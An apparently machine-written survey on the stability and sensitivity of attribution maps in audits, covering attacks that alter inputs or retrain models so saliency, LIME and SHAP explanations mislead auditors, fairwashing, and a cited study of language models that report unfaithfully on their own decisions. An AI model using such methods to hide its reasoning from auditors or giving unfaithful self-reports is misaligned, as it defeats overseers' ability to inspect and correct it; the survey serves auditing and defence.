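# Stability and sensitivity of model explanations in audits of adversarial AI systems

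## What an auditor asks of an explanation

An attribution map is a list of scores, one per input feature, that measure how much each feature mattered to a machine-learning model's output. The features might be income and age in a loan model, words or sentences in a language model, or pixels in an image classifier, where the map is called a saliency map. Methods for computing these maps belong to the field of explainable AI. Engineers use the maps to find bugs, companies use them to justify decisions to customers, and auditors use them to examine systems that somebody else built. The developer, the provider or a user of the system may gain from a misleading map, so auditors want maps that resist manipulation. They also want maps that change when the model's reasoning changes, and one map may not be able to do both.

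Suppose an auditor is comparing two loan models that give the same answer for every applicant on file. One scores people by income and the other by neighbourhood, which rises and falls exactly with income in these records. The models would treat a well-paid applicant from a poor neighbourhood very differently, so the auditor has to determine whether they reach their answers in the same way. No accuracy test on these records can show this, because the models' outputs are identical.

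Real models that make the same predictions can also have different explanations. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) trained four tree-based models and one linear model on each of 24 datasets, kept only the test cases on which all five agreed, and compared how the maps ranked the features. Rankings from two tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.676, while those from a tree-based and a linear model averaged only 0.415. For defendants whom both kinds of model rated high-risk, one map ranked prior convictions first and the other ranked age first. Some of the difference between tree-based and linear models may come from the study's use of a different algorithm to compute the maps for each kind.

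Language models can similarly agree more on their outputs than on which parts of the prompt affect those outputs. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models yes-or-no reading questions, deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, and recorded how far each deletion moved the model's confidence in its answer. For the median pair of models, one model's confidence accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of the deletions on one model accounted for only 45% of the variation in their effects on the other. On questions that both models answered correctly, the deletion effects agreed more closely than the confidence did, so part of the apparent agreement on outputs was just agreement about which answer was right.

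### Five ways to compute a map

Take the linear model f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and the input (2, 4), for which the output is 10. How much each feature matters depends on how we measure it. One measure is the pair of weights, (3, 1). An extra unit of the first feature moves the output three times as far as an extra unit of the second. Another measure compares the input with a reference, such as the average case (1, 1), whose output is 4. The first feature contributes 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 of the difference of 6, and the second contributes 1 × (4 − 1) = 3. So the first feature dominates if we use the weights and ties with the second if we use the reference, and both answers are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that none is free of such assumptions.

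The plain gradient extends the answer by weights to any smooth model. The score of feature i is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes:

φᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

A known weakness of using the gradient as an explanation is saturation. Where the model's output has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even for the features that brought the output to that level.

Integrated Gradients extends the answer by reference. It averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

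φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. How they divide the total depends on the reference x′. For the model x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey calculate scores of (½, ½) with the reference (0, 0), but (0, 1) with the reference (1, 0).

SmoothGrad adds random noise ε to the input many times and averages the gradients:

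φᵢ(x) = average over ε of ∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ

SmoothGrad, the simplest case of smoothing, averages gradients. The average exactly equals the gradient of a blurred copy of the model, so SmoothGrad accurately describes a slightly different model from the one under audit. A common variant averages the absolute values of the gradients, but the result is not the gradient of any blurred model.

LIME needs no gradients. It hides random subsets of the input's features, records the model's output for each altered input, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to altered inputs closer to the original. It uses the linear model's coefficients as the attribution map.

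SHAP borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a payoff among players. Start with every feature unknown, reveal the features one at a time in random order, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. The score is the average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of features already revealed, and v(S) is the expected output when only those features are known. In a linear model with weights wⱼ, the usual version of SHAP reduces to wⱼ × (xⱼ − the average of feature j), which gives the (3, 3) computed above.

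The phrase "when only those are known" can be read in two ways, which give different results for the two loan models. Suppose both features are measured from their averages, the income model is 2x₁, the neighbourhood model is 2x₂, and an applicant has x₁ = x₂ = 1. Interventional SHAP fills in an unknown feature with values from the whole population, regardless of the known feature's value. It gives the income model the map (2, 0) and the neighbourhood model (0, 2). Conditional SHAP fills in only values that occur together with the known ones. Since each feature can be inferred from the other, both models get (1, 1), and an auditor who used conditional SHAP would wrongly conclude that the models were the same. Interventional SHAP distinguishes them only by querying them on combinations that never occur in the records, such as a high income in a poor neighbourhood. Such inputs lie off the data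 manifold, the small part of all possible inputs where realistic data lie. Ordinary testing never covers these inputs, so a developer is free to shape the model's behaviour on them.

All five depend only on the function that the model computes, so two networks that give the same output for every input get the same map, however different their inner workings. Sarpong and Commey list this property as an axiom, implementation invariance, and it is useful for many purposes. But it also means that an auditor can use a map to detect a difference in reasoning only if that difference would change the output for some input.

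### Who might cheat

*SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's survey of attacks on explanations, sorts the attacks by what the attacker controls, which also determines most of what the auditor can see.

In input manipulation, someone who controls only the input can make a small change to it that leaves the prediction alone but changes the explanation map. In the notation of Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, x becomes x′ such that f(x) ≈ f(x′) while the two maps differ visibly. For instance, a doctored scan could keep its diagnosis while the map points away from the tumour. The auditor has an untampered model and a correctly computed map but lacks the original input, and the change may be too faint for a person to notice.

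A developer can alter a model, or build one from scratch, so that it produces misleading attribution maps for ordinary inputs. The altered model still has to pass acceptance tests. Noppel and Wressnegger formalise this requirement in two ways: the model's accuracy may fall by at most a small amount ε, or its predictions may differ from the original model's on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The auditor may have full access to the altered model, including its weights, and can choose the inputs and the attribution method, but has no clean copy to compare it with.

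The provider of a system can mislead an auditor most easily, because the explanation it hands over need not come from the deployed model. It can train a set of unbiased stand-in models and, for each decision, show the explanation from the stand-in whose prediction is closest to the real one. Researchers call this fairwashing. Better attribution methods do not help if the provider does not run them. The deployed model still makes every prediction, so checking the outputs does not reveal the substitution. The auditor sees the decisions and the explanations supplied with them. An auditor with permission to query the model could compute a LIME or SHAP map independently, but auditors often get narrower access.

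### Stability, sensitivity and faithfulness

E(f, x) denotes the map of model f at input x, and d denotes a distance between two maps, such as the sum of absolute differences or the amount by which two rankings disagree.

Input stability means that the map changes little when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. Formally, the quantity

max d(E(f, x′), E(f, x)), over all x′ within distance r of x that receive the same prediction

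is small. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, collect this formula, without the condition on the prediction, under the name max-sensitivity, alongside a version that takes the average over nearby inputs. The maximum is the right choice against an attacker, who will look for the worst case, and the average suits random noise. The condition on the prediction comes from Noppel and Wressnegger. If the label flips from dog to cat, the map answers a new question and ought to move.

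Model stability means the map changes little when someone alters the model but its predictions stay the same. Let H(f) be the set of harmless variants of f, such as the same network retrained from another random starting point. The map is stable if d(E(f′, x), E(f, x)) is small for every f′ in H(f).

Discriminative sensitivity means that the map differs reliably between models that reach their outputs in different ways. For two such models f and g, d(E(f, x), E(g, x)) is clearly larger than the distances that harmless changes produce. The term is easy to misread because much of the literature uses "sensitivity" alone to mean instability, which is undesirable. Subhash and colleagues use the same word for a test that compares a trained network's map with that of a randomly initialised one, where a large difference is the desired result.

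The last two definitions nearly contradict each other. Replacing the income model with the neighbourhood model changes no prediction on file. If preserving predictions were enough to make a change harmless, model stability would require the map to stay the same, while discriminative sensitivity would require it to change. No formula determines which changes count as harmless, so somebody has to make that judgement about the system and its use before the two definitions are compatible.

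Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model uses, and researchers measure it in different ways. Some delete the features with the highest scores and check that the output drops. Others check that deleting features with scores near zero has no effect, or fit a simpler model and measure how well it imitates the original. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, scored three attribution methods on one image classifier with different measures of faithfulness. The plain gradient ranked best or worst of the three depending on the measure, so a claim that an explanation is faithful means little unless the measure is stated.

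Each of these properties is of little use alone. A method that returns the same map, (0.5, 0.5), for every model and every input has perfect input stability and model stability, since every distance is zero, but it carries no information. A method that only minimises change provably ends up returning a constant map like this. Noppel and Wressnegger put identical explanations for all inputs at the top of their robustness scale and dismiss them as useless. A method that ignores the model and returns random numbers appears sensitive because its maps of two different models differ a great deal, but two of its maps of the same model differ just as much.

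### Comparing two models with one number

The failure of random noise suggests the right comparison. Divide the typical distance between maps of different models by the typical distance between maps of one model under harmless changes:

ratio = (average distance between a map of f and a map of g) ÷ (average distance between two maps of the same model)

Both averages are over harmless variants, and each distance is between maps for the same input. A ratio near 1 means that an auditor cannot use the map to tell the models apart.

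For example, an auditor retrains each of two models three times and computes a two-feature map for the same applicant after each retraining. Model A yields (0.8, 0.2), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1). Model B yields (0.4, 0.6), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5). The distance between two maps is the sum of their absolute differences. Model A's three pairs are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 apart, an average of 0.27, and Model B's pairs have the same average. The nine pairs that match an A with a B average 0.80, so the ratio of between-model to within-model distance is 3.

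| Method | Within one model | Between models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original maps | 0.27 | 0.80 | 3 |
| Every map moved halfway to (0.5, 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Constant map | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Random maps (u, 1 − u), u uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The second row shows that claims of improved stability can be misleading. Pulling every map towards the middle halves the instability but does not improve the auditor's ability to discriminate. The constant map gives zero divided by zero, which is best read as no information.

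An average can also overstate how well a method works in an adversarial audit. The two most distant maps of model A are 0.4 apart, and so are the closest maps of A and B. If a developer can choose which variant to submit, the relevant figure is the smallest distance between models divided by the largest distance within one, which is 1 in this example. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) contains a real case of such overlap. It compares language models that report faithfully on their own decisions with models that do not, by measuring how similar each model's attribution scores are when it decides and when it reports. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful group and 0.08 for the unfaithful one. This difference of 0.26 between the groups is solid, but it equals one standard deviation within the faithful group, so a verdict on a single model would often be wrong.

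Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) set a precedent for this idea in *How Good is your Explanation?*. They trained image classifiers on overlapping portions of a dataset and measured the distance between the classifiers' explanation maps for the same image. They grouped these distances by whether both classifiers were right or only one was, then measured how well a single cut-off could separate the two groups. A method that always produced the same map would score perfectly on their companion measure of stability but fail this test. Networks with a built-in limit on how fast the output can change did better than ordinary ones on both measures, an early hint that the two aims need not conflict. However, the two groups differ in whether the classifiers' predictions agree, whereas an auditor has to compare explanations after the predictions have been matched.

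Most of the difficulty comes from the denominator, which depends heavily on the type of model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds. On a fixed test set, 23% of feature pairs had an unstable order of importance. When the test set varied as well, the figure rose to 37%. Thackshanaramana B retrained XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, with new seeds and got identical rankings every time, probably because XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings. A denominator of zero would make any difference between models look infinitely large. In the same study, rankings from two neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, compared with 0.509 for a neural network and a tree-based model. If disagreement is measured as one minus the correlation, the ratio is only about 1.1.

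The variation also has to be measured on individual inputs. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) makes this point about a related statistic, the share of variation in models' responses to noisy text that depends on which model is responding. With averages over a whole dataset, the random variation within a model shrinks as the dataset grows, so any two models can look arbitrarily distinct on a large enough benchmark.

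Averaging the ratio over many inputs has the opposite fault. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) observes that an average over samples captures only consistent differences. Suppose models A and B reason differently on 1% of applicants. Their maps are 0.80 apart on those applicants and the usual 0.27 apart on the rest, so the overall ratio is 1.02. A developer with something to hide would aim for a ratio this close to 1, so an auditor needs to see the ratio for each input, or at least for the groups of inputs where misconduct would matter.

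A map can have a high ratio without being faithful. Suppose a method printed each model's serial number as a heatmap. It would always separate the income model from the neighbourhood model, and its maps would stay stable through retraining if the serial numbers did, but they would contain no information about income or neighbourhood. The ratio measures whether a map can distinguish two models. To check that it does so for the right reason, the tester needs either a named measure of faithfulness or a pair of models whose difference is already known.

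## Experiments that change the map by changing the input

An attacker who controls only the input, and wants a different attribution map without anyone noticing, faces a constrained optimisation problem. If δ is the change to the input, the attacker has to

maximise d(E(f, x + δ), E(f, x)) over δ

subject to two conditions: f predicts the same class for x + δ as for x, and |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i.

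The limit ε keeps the change to the input too faint to see. The largest change in the map that an attacker could cause within this limit is the max-sensitivity from the definition of input stability. An attack experiment searches for that maximum but may not find it. A successful attack therefore proves that the map can change at least as much as it did in the attack, while a failed attack may just mean that the search was poor.

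Baniecki and Biecek credit Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, with the first attack that changes the map by changing the input. They used 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had labelled correctly, and computed maps with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activations with those for a reference input. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They changed no labels and had little effect on the model's confidence, but they moved the high scores to places that no person would consider relevant. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the most important region became a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. Explanations that list influential training examples were no safer, since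 on average only two of the top five examples kept their place.

Even random noise changed the maps. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel's value by 8, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 with every method they tested. This makes the change look larger than it would to a viewer, because a highlight that shifts by one pixel counts as a complete miss. The maps kept their overall shape under random noise, but the attacks changed it.

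*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed that the attacker can also choose the new map. An altered photograph of a dog produced the map of a cat, and another altered image produced a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The tests covered six methods on VGG-16, a larger classifier, with 100 images for each method. The methods included Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods, and three other networks gave comparable results. The attack also kept all the class probabilities almost fixed, with a median change of about 0.001.

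### Why a small step can turn the gradient

The inputs that give the same output as x form a surface, and the gradient at x is perpendicular to it, just as the steepest way up a hill crosses the contour lines at right angles. An attacker can move the input along this surface without changing the output. The map does not change if the surface is flat, because the perpendicular direction is the same everywhere, but even a short move turns the gradient a long way where the surface bends sharply.

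The function f(x) = x₁² + x₂² has gradient (2x₁, 2x₂), and its output is constant on any circle around the origin. At (0.1, 0), the output is 0.01 and the gradient map is (0.2, 0), so the first feature has all the importance. Moving 0.157 along the circle to (0, 0.1) leaves the output at 0.01 but changes the map to (0, 0.2), so the second feature now has all the importance. From (10, 0), a move of the same length along the circle of radius 10 only changes the map from (20, 0) to about (20, 0.3).

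Dombrowski and colleagues turned this picture into a theorem. Let n(x) be the gradient divided by its own length, so that only its direction counts. For two inputs p and q on the same surface,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ (largest curvature of the surface) × (distance from p to q along the surface)

The curvature of a circle is one divided by its radius. On the small circle the bound is therefore 10 × 0.157 = 1.57, and the actual change is 1.41. On the large circle the bound is 0.016. The second derivatives of f are the same in both places, but the map turns further on the small circle because the gradient there is shorter, so the same absolute change in the gradient has more effect on its direction. By this reasoning, saturation makes a map especially sensitive to changes in the input, because it also shortens the gradient.

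Most image classifiers are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Their surfaces of constant output are made of flat pieces that meet at sharp folds. The curvature at these folds is infinite, so the theorem sets no limit on how much the classifiers' maps can change. If the folds are rounded off in a copy of the network, the theorem does set a limit, and more rounding lowers it. This is the reasoning behind smoothing as a defence. Even then, two images that look identical can be far apart when the distance is measured along a winding surface, and the theorem allows them to have very different maps.

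*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) derives a simpler bound for a model with a single layer. The model is f(x) = H(w·x), where w is a list of weights and H is a smooth curve such as the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here, s denotes w·x and s′ denotes w·x′.

1. The gradient at x is H′(s)w, so the gradients at x and x′ differ by |H′(s′) − H′(s)| × ‖w‖.
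2. Let K be the largest curvature of H, meaning the largest absolute value of its second derivative. The slope of H can change by at most K per unit, so |H′(s′) − H′(s)| ≤ K × |s′ − s|.
3. The difference s′ − s equals w·(x′ − x), whose size is at most ‖w‖ × ‖x′ − x‖.

Putting these together gives

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ K × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

For the sigmoid, K is about 0.096. If the weights have length 10 and the input moves by 0.1, the gradient can change by at most 0.96, which is substantial for a gradient whose length never exceeds 2.5. Halving the weights divides the bound by four.

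The bound shows how curvature and large weights make a gradient unstable, but the attack cannot work on the single-layer model the bound describes. That model's gradient is always a multiple of w, so the features keep the same relative importance at every input. Because the sigmoid is strictly increasing, two inputs with the same output have the same sigmoid input s, and therefore the same gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues note that in such a model, the direction that changes the map most also changes the prediction most.

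With a second layer the two directions come apart. The gradient is then a mixture of several weight vectors, and the input determines the proportions:

∇f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ g′(wⱼ·x) wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight vector of hidden unit j, vⱼ is that unit's weight in the output, and g is the activation function. An attacker can change the mixture without changing the output by raising one unit's contribution and lowering another's. The model x₁² + x₂² is such a network, with two hidden units and squaring as its activation.

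The number of pixels matters too, because many invisible changes add up. Suppose a weight vector w of length 1 is spread evenly over n inputs x. Moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts w·x by √n × ε. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the shift is 388ε. For a 32 × 32 image it is 55ε. Ghorbani and colleagues did find the maps of small images harder to disturb, although they used a different network for those images.

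Curvature only partly explains these experimental results. Bhusal and colleagues' bound for Integrated Gradients has a second term that remains even when the curvature is zero, because moving the input also changes its distance from the reference. On the bounds alone, Integrated Gradients has no advantage over the plain gradient. It probably resisted attack better because an attacker has to change the direction of many gradients along the path at once.

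### Attacks with less access, and attacks on sound

The two early attacks needed the model's gradients, which an outside user rarely has. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) describe a single-step attack that needs only the model's predictions and explanations. They measured the total change in the map as a percentage of the original map's total, and compared it with the change caused by random noise. At one setting that altered the image only faintly, with a fast approximation of SHAP as the explanation method, the attack changed a vision transformer's maps by 71.9%, compared with 31.5% for noise, while the model's confidence moved by about one percentage point.

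The results were much weaker for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, which builds its answer from local patterns. At the same setting, its maps changed by 37.6% under attack and 35.4% under noise. When the attack altered fewer pixels, it changed the maps less than noise did (11.5% against 15.1%). So for ResNet-18, the experiment mostly confirms that almost any disturbance changes the map. Some of the change may be accurate, since the altered images contain faint traces of another object.

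Explanations of audio models can be manipulated in the same way. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026), Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski attacked detectors of audio deepfakes, which are synthetic recordings that pass for real ones. They made only changes that are inaudible according to a model of human hearing. The detectors' verdicts stayed the same while the maps shifted, both for LRP and for Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a network's internal layers. The maps shifted in consistent directions in the attention-based detectors but scattered in the convolutional one. An auditor might dismiss a scattered map as noise, but would have no reason to doubt one that an attacker had steered towards a plausible region. The comparison included only one convolutional detector, so the difference may not hold for others.

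### Which methods held up under which noise

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, makes the broadest comparison, testing ten explanation methods on chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions. Eight of the methods were run on four convolutional networks and the other two on four transformers. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 2 on the 255-point scale, a quarter of Ghorbani and colleagues' limit. The study also tested three ordinary kinds of damage: lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle (grainy sensor noise).

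Repetto and colleagues scored the similarity of the maps before and after in several ways. Structural similarity compares the local patterns of two maps in detail. Their own agreement score first blurs the maps slightly, so that highlights on neighbouring pixels count as a match. Identical maps score 1 on both measures. The table averages their results for the skin images over the four networks of each type and, for ordinary noise, over all three kinds of noise.

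| Method | Networks | Attack: structural similarity | Attack: agreement | Ordinary noise: structural similarity | Ordinary noise: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Convolutional | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Convolutional | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| AttnLRP | Transformer | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| LibraGrad | Transformer | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

SmoothGrad withstood the attack best on convolutional networks, and AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, withstood it best on transformers. Under ordinary noise, Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, was best at keeping its highlights in the right region on convolutional networks, and LibraGrad, a gradient-based method, was best at this on transformers, though AttnLRP still preserved more fine detail than LibraGrad. A hospital that chose a method because it tolerates JPEG compression could therefore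 end up with one that is easy to attack.

Whether a method looks stable also depends on which similarity score is used. Under attack, the plain gradient had a structural similarity of only 0.29 on the skin images, yet its agreement score of 0.67 was close to SmoothGrad's. Individual pixels in its maps changed, but roughly the same areas stayed highlighted. Someone who uses a map to choose where to take a biopsy may care only about which area is highlighted.

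Some of the change in the maps under ordinary noise came from changes in the networks' predictions, not from unstable explanations. JPEG compression and speckle cut accuracy from above 90% to between 72% and 83%, so many of the maps were for a new prediction. Lower contrast barely affected accuracy, and with that noise alone, structural similarity averaged 0.84 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.70 for SmoothGrad.

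AttnLRP's results also qualify the evidence that transformers have fragile explanations. Pesce et al. and Kitłowski et al. both found attention-based models easier to manipulate, but in the medical comparison the steadiest maps under attack came from transformers. The explanation method seems to matter at least as much as the type of network. These scores don't guarantee stability under a stronger attack, and a method can also score well by blurring away the detail that would distinguish one model from another.

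### Whether the network or the explanation is at fault

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that tests like these attribute the network's own instability to the explanation. Two scans can look identical and receive the same label even though the model is 99% confident about one and 55% confident about the other. Because the model responded differently to the two scans, accurate maps of them should differ too. A test that checks only the label would count that difference as a failure of the explanation method.

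The proposed measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness, compares maps only between inputs that the model treats as similar. An input qualifies if it is close to the original and if its raw score for the predicted class, before the network converts scores into probabilities, is within δ of the original's. The measure is the average distance between the original map and the maps of qualifying inputs. The test used six models, a good one and a poor one trained on each of three image datasets. On one dataset, an older measure of sensitivity ranked Integrated Gradients last among the methods for the good model but fourth for the poor model. On each dataset, the new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both models.

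A constant order is weak evidence that a measure isolates the explanation method, since any measure that ignored the model would also produce one. The new measure is also an average, so it can miss the worst case. In addition, the model's outputs for the test inputs were not very similar. Kiourti and colleagues set δ to 5, and if the scores for the other classes stay the same, a shift of 5 in the predicted class's score changes its odds by a factor of about 148.

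Their objection applies to some attack results. Pesce and colleagues' attack moved ResNet-18's confidence more than twice as far as random noise did, which could explain why it changed the maps slightly more. But the objection does not apply to Dombrowski and colleagues' attack, which kept all the class probabilities almost fixed and, in tests on further networks, the raw scores too. Their attack would look more damaging under Relative Output Stability, a score Bhusal and colleagues use, which divides the change in the map by the change in the output. When the output hardly moves, even a modest change in the map gives a very poor score.

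Ghorbani and colleagues had already acknowledged that the instability comes from the network. The plain gradient is correct both before and after the attack, because the network responds differently at the two points. But the explanation method also contributes, because it determines how much the network's curvature affects the map. The effect is smaller with SmoothGrad. On the same four networks in the medical comparison, attacks left SmoothGrad's maps with a structural similarity of 0.73 and the plain gradient's with 0.29. SmoothGrad may be less faithful to the network, however. Kiourti and colleagues ranked it second for robustness but last for fidelity, which they measured by how well the scores of a group of features predict the change in output when those features are removed.

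A doctored scan misleads an auditor even though the gradient is mathematically correct. The map highlights healthy tissue, so the auditor may conclude that the model ignored the tumour, or a doctor may take a biopsy from the wrong place. The auditor wants to know which part of the scan supports the diagnosis, but the gradient only shows how the output would respond to changes too small to see.

The remedy depends on the source of the fault. Baniecki and Biecek describe an open debate over whether to repair the explanation methods or to train models whose outputs curve less. An auditor can switch to a more stable method without permission, but only the developer can retrain the model.

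## Experiments in which the developer changes the model

A developer can retrain a model to make its attribution maps more stable, but also to make them misleading. The retraining can leave the model's predictions on real data unchanged, because real data determine only part of how a model behaves, and attribution maps often depend on the rest.

### When two features are always equal

If two features, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every record, the models f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₂ give the same output for every record. But their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an auditor who relied on the gradient would conclude that f uses only the first feature and g only the second.

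Many other models agree with f on the data. For any number λ, the model

f(x) + λ(x₁ − x₂)

gives the same output as f whenever x₁ = x₂, and its gradient is (1 + λ, −λ). Choosing λ = −1 produces g, λ = −½ produces the map (½, ½), and λ = 1,000 produces (1001, −1000). The two scores always add up to 1, because raising both features together must raise the output at the same rate in all these models. The data fix that sum and leave the rest of the map free.

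A developer who replaces f with g may have manipulated the map or built a model that works differently. Which of these is true depends on how the two models behave on inputs outside the data. At (1, 0), f outputs 1 and g outputs 0. If the features are income and neighbourhood, as in the earlier loan models, next year's applicants could include someone whom f accepts and g rejects. The maps then show a real difference between the models that doesn't appear in the records. But if x₁ and x₂ are the same salary in two columns, only a data-entry error could make them differ, and the difference between the maps has no practical meaning. The records look identical in both cases, so the auditor has to know where the features come from.

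Researchers treat such differences in more than one way. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) counts the ways of fitting a dataset that lead to different predictions on data from outside the training distribution, so a difference matters only if it would change those predictions. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) treats different maps as a sign that the models reach their predictions by different processes, even when the predictions are the same. It also found large differences that nobody had deliberately introduced. On a dataset of German loan applicants, models with similar accuracy agreed, on average, on fewer than two of the five most important features.

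*Selective Ensembles* also proves that two networks can give the same label to every possible input and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. This is possible because the label depends only on which side of a threshold the score falls. With a threshold of 0, the scores x₁ and x₁(2 + x₂²) always give the same label, but at (1, 2) their gradients are (1, 0) and (6, 4). If a system reports only labels, no query can reveal this difference.

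### Altered image classifiers

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, ran what they believed were the first experiments of this kind. They altered three standard image classifiers (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) and tested them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of the altered networks produced saliency maps that highlighted the frame of the picture, whatever it showed. In others, the pixels that had originally scored highest received low scores. Another variant swapped the maps for two classes, so that when a picture contained both an elephant and a fire engine, the map for "African elephant" highlighted the fire engine.

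Accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. Using a threshold they chose themselves, Heo and colleagues succeeded in making Grad-CAM highlight the frame for 82% to 97% of 10,000 test images, depending on the network. Swapping the maps of two classes was less reliable. With LRP, it worked for about 95% of the test images on VGG19 but for none on DenseNet121.

A second explanation method would have exposed some of these networks. When Heo and colleagues altered VGG19 to make Grad-CAM highlight the frame, only 6% of its LRP maps met the same threshold. But when they altered DenseNet121 in the same way, 92% of its gradient maps also met the threshold, so an auditor cannot depend on checking against a second method.

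Heo and colleagues also tested whether altering a network's maps had changed its reasoning. They disrupted the pixels of an image group by group, starting with those that a map scored highest, and recorded how quickly the prediction weakened. They ran this deletion test on DenseNet121 before and after altering its Grad-CAM maps. Following the original map's order weakened both networks' predictions at almost the same rate. Following the new map's order weakened both more slowly than a random order did. By this measure of faithfulness, the altered network still relied on the pixels that the original map highlighted, and the new map misrepresented which pixels mattered.

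Photographs with disrupted pixels are unrealistic, so the two networks also behaved alike on some inputs outside the data distribution. This suggests that the explanation was manipulated without a change in the network's reasoning, although the test covered only one altered network. Grad-CAM can be manipulated this way because it depends on a network's internal layers, which can change even if the function the network computes does not.

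### Why the maps have so much freedom

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that the two-feature example is a small case of something general. Suppose the inputs have D features, but real data vary in only d independent directions. For any model and any target map, there is another model that gives the same output on all real data and has a gradient map close to the target. The argument runs as follows:

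1. The two models agree on real data, so they must have the same slopes in the d directions along the data.
2. Nothing fixes the slopes in the other D − d directions, so the new model can match the target there exactly.
3. All of the error therefore comes from d directions. If the scores are scaled to lie between −½ and ½, the squared error in each direction is at most 1, so the mean squared error is at most d/D.

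With two equal features, d/D is ½, so the bound is weak. But a 28 × 28 pixel image has 784 features, and if the images varied in only 14 independent ways, the bound would be 14/784, or about 0.018. The theorem covers the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and a simple form of LRP.

Anders and colleagues then altered real classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs so that their maps showed the number 42. The new maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target on both training and test images. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the mean squared change in the output probabilities was about 0.001, so a typical probability moved by roughly 0.03. The predictions were therefore very close to the originals, whereas in the theorem they are identical. A single altered network produced false maps with the plain gradient, the gradient times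 the input and Integrated Gradients, so comparing these three methods would not have revealed the alteration.

Their simplest example is a loan model that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is then zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the model's output without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. For an applicant with an income of 1 and taxes of 0.4, multiplying each weight by the feature's value gives scores of 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes, which makes gender's score of 0.9 look negligible.

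The map correctly shows that the altered model is extremely sensitive to income and taxes separately, but it is misleading about what drives the decisions. If an applicant's recorded taxes were wrong by 0.01, the applicant's score would move by 10, more than five times the gap of 1.8 between a man and a woman with the same finances. But as long as taxes follow income, the map's large scores for the two cancel out to leave 0.1, and gender dominates every decision. An auditor who knew the tax rate could see this by adding the two scores together.

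### Models that respond differently to LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP query a model on altered records, many of which look nothing like real ones, so a model can discriminate on real records but respond harmlessly to the queries. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) tested this with three datasets: COMPAS, which covers 6,172 defendants in Florida; a dataset on crime in 1,994 US communities; and German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants. The original models made every prediction from race alone or, for the loans, from gender alone. The modified models did the same on real records but used a harmless decoy feature on inputs that looked artificial.

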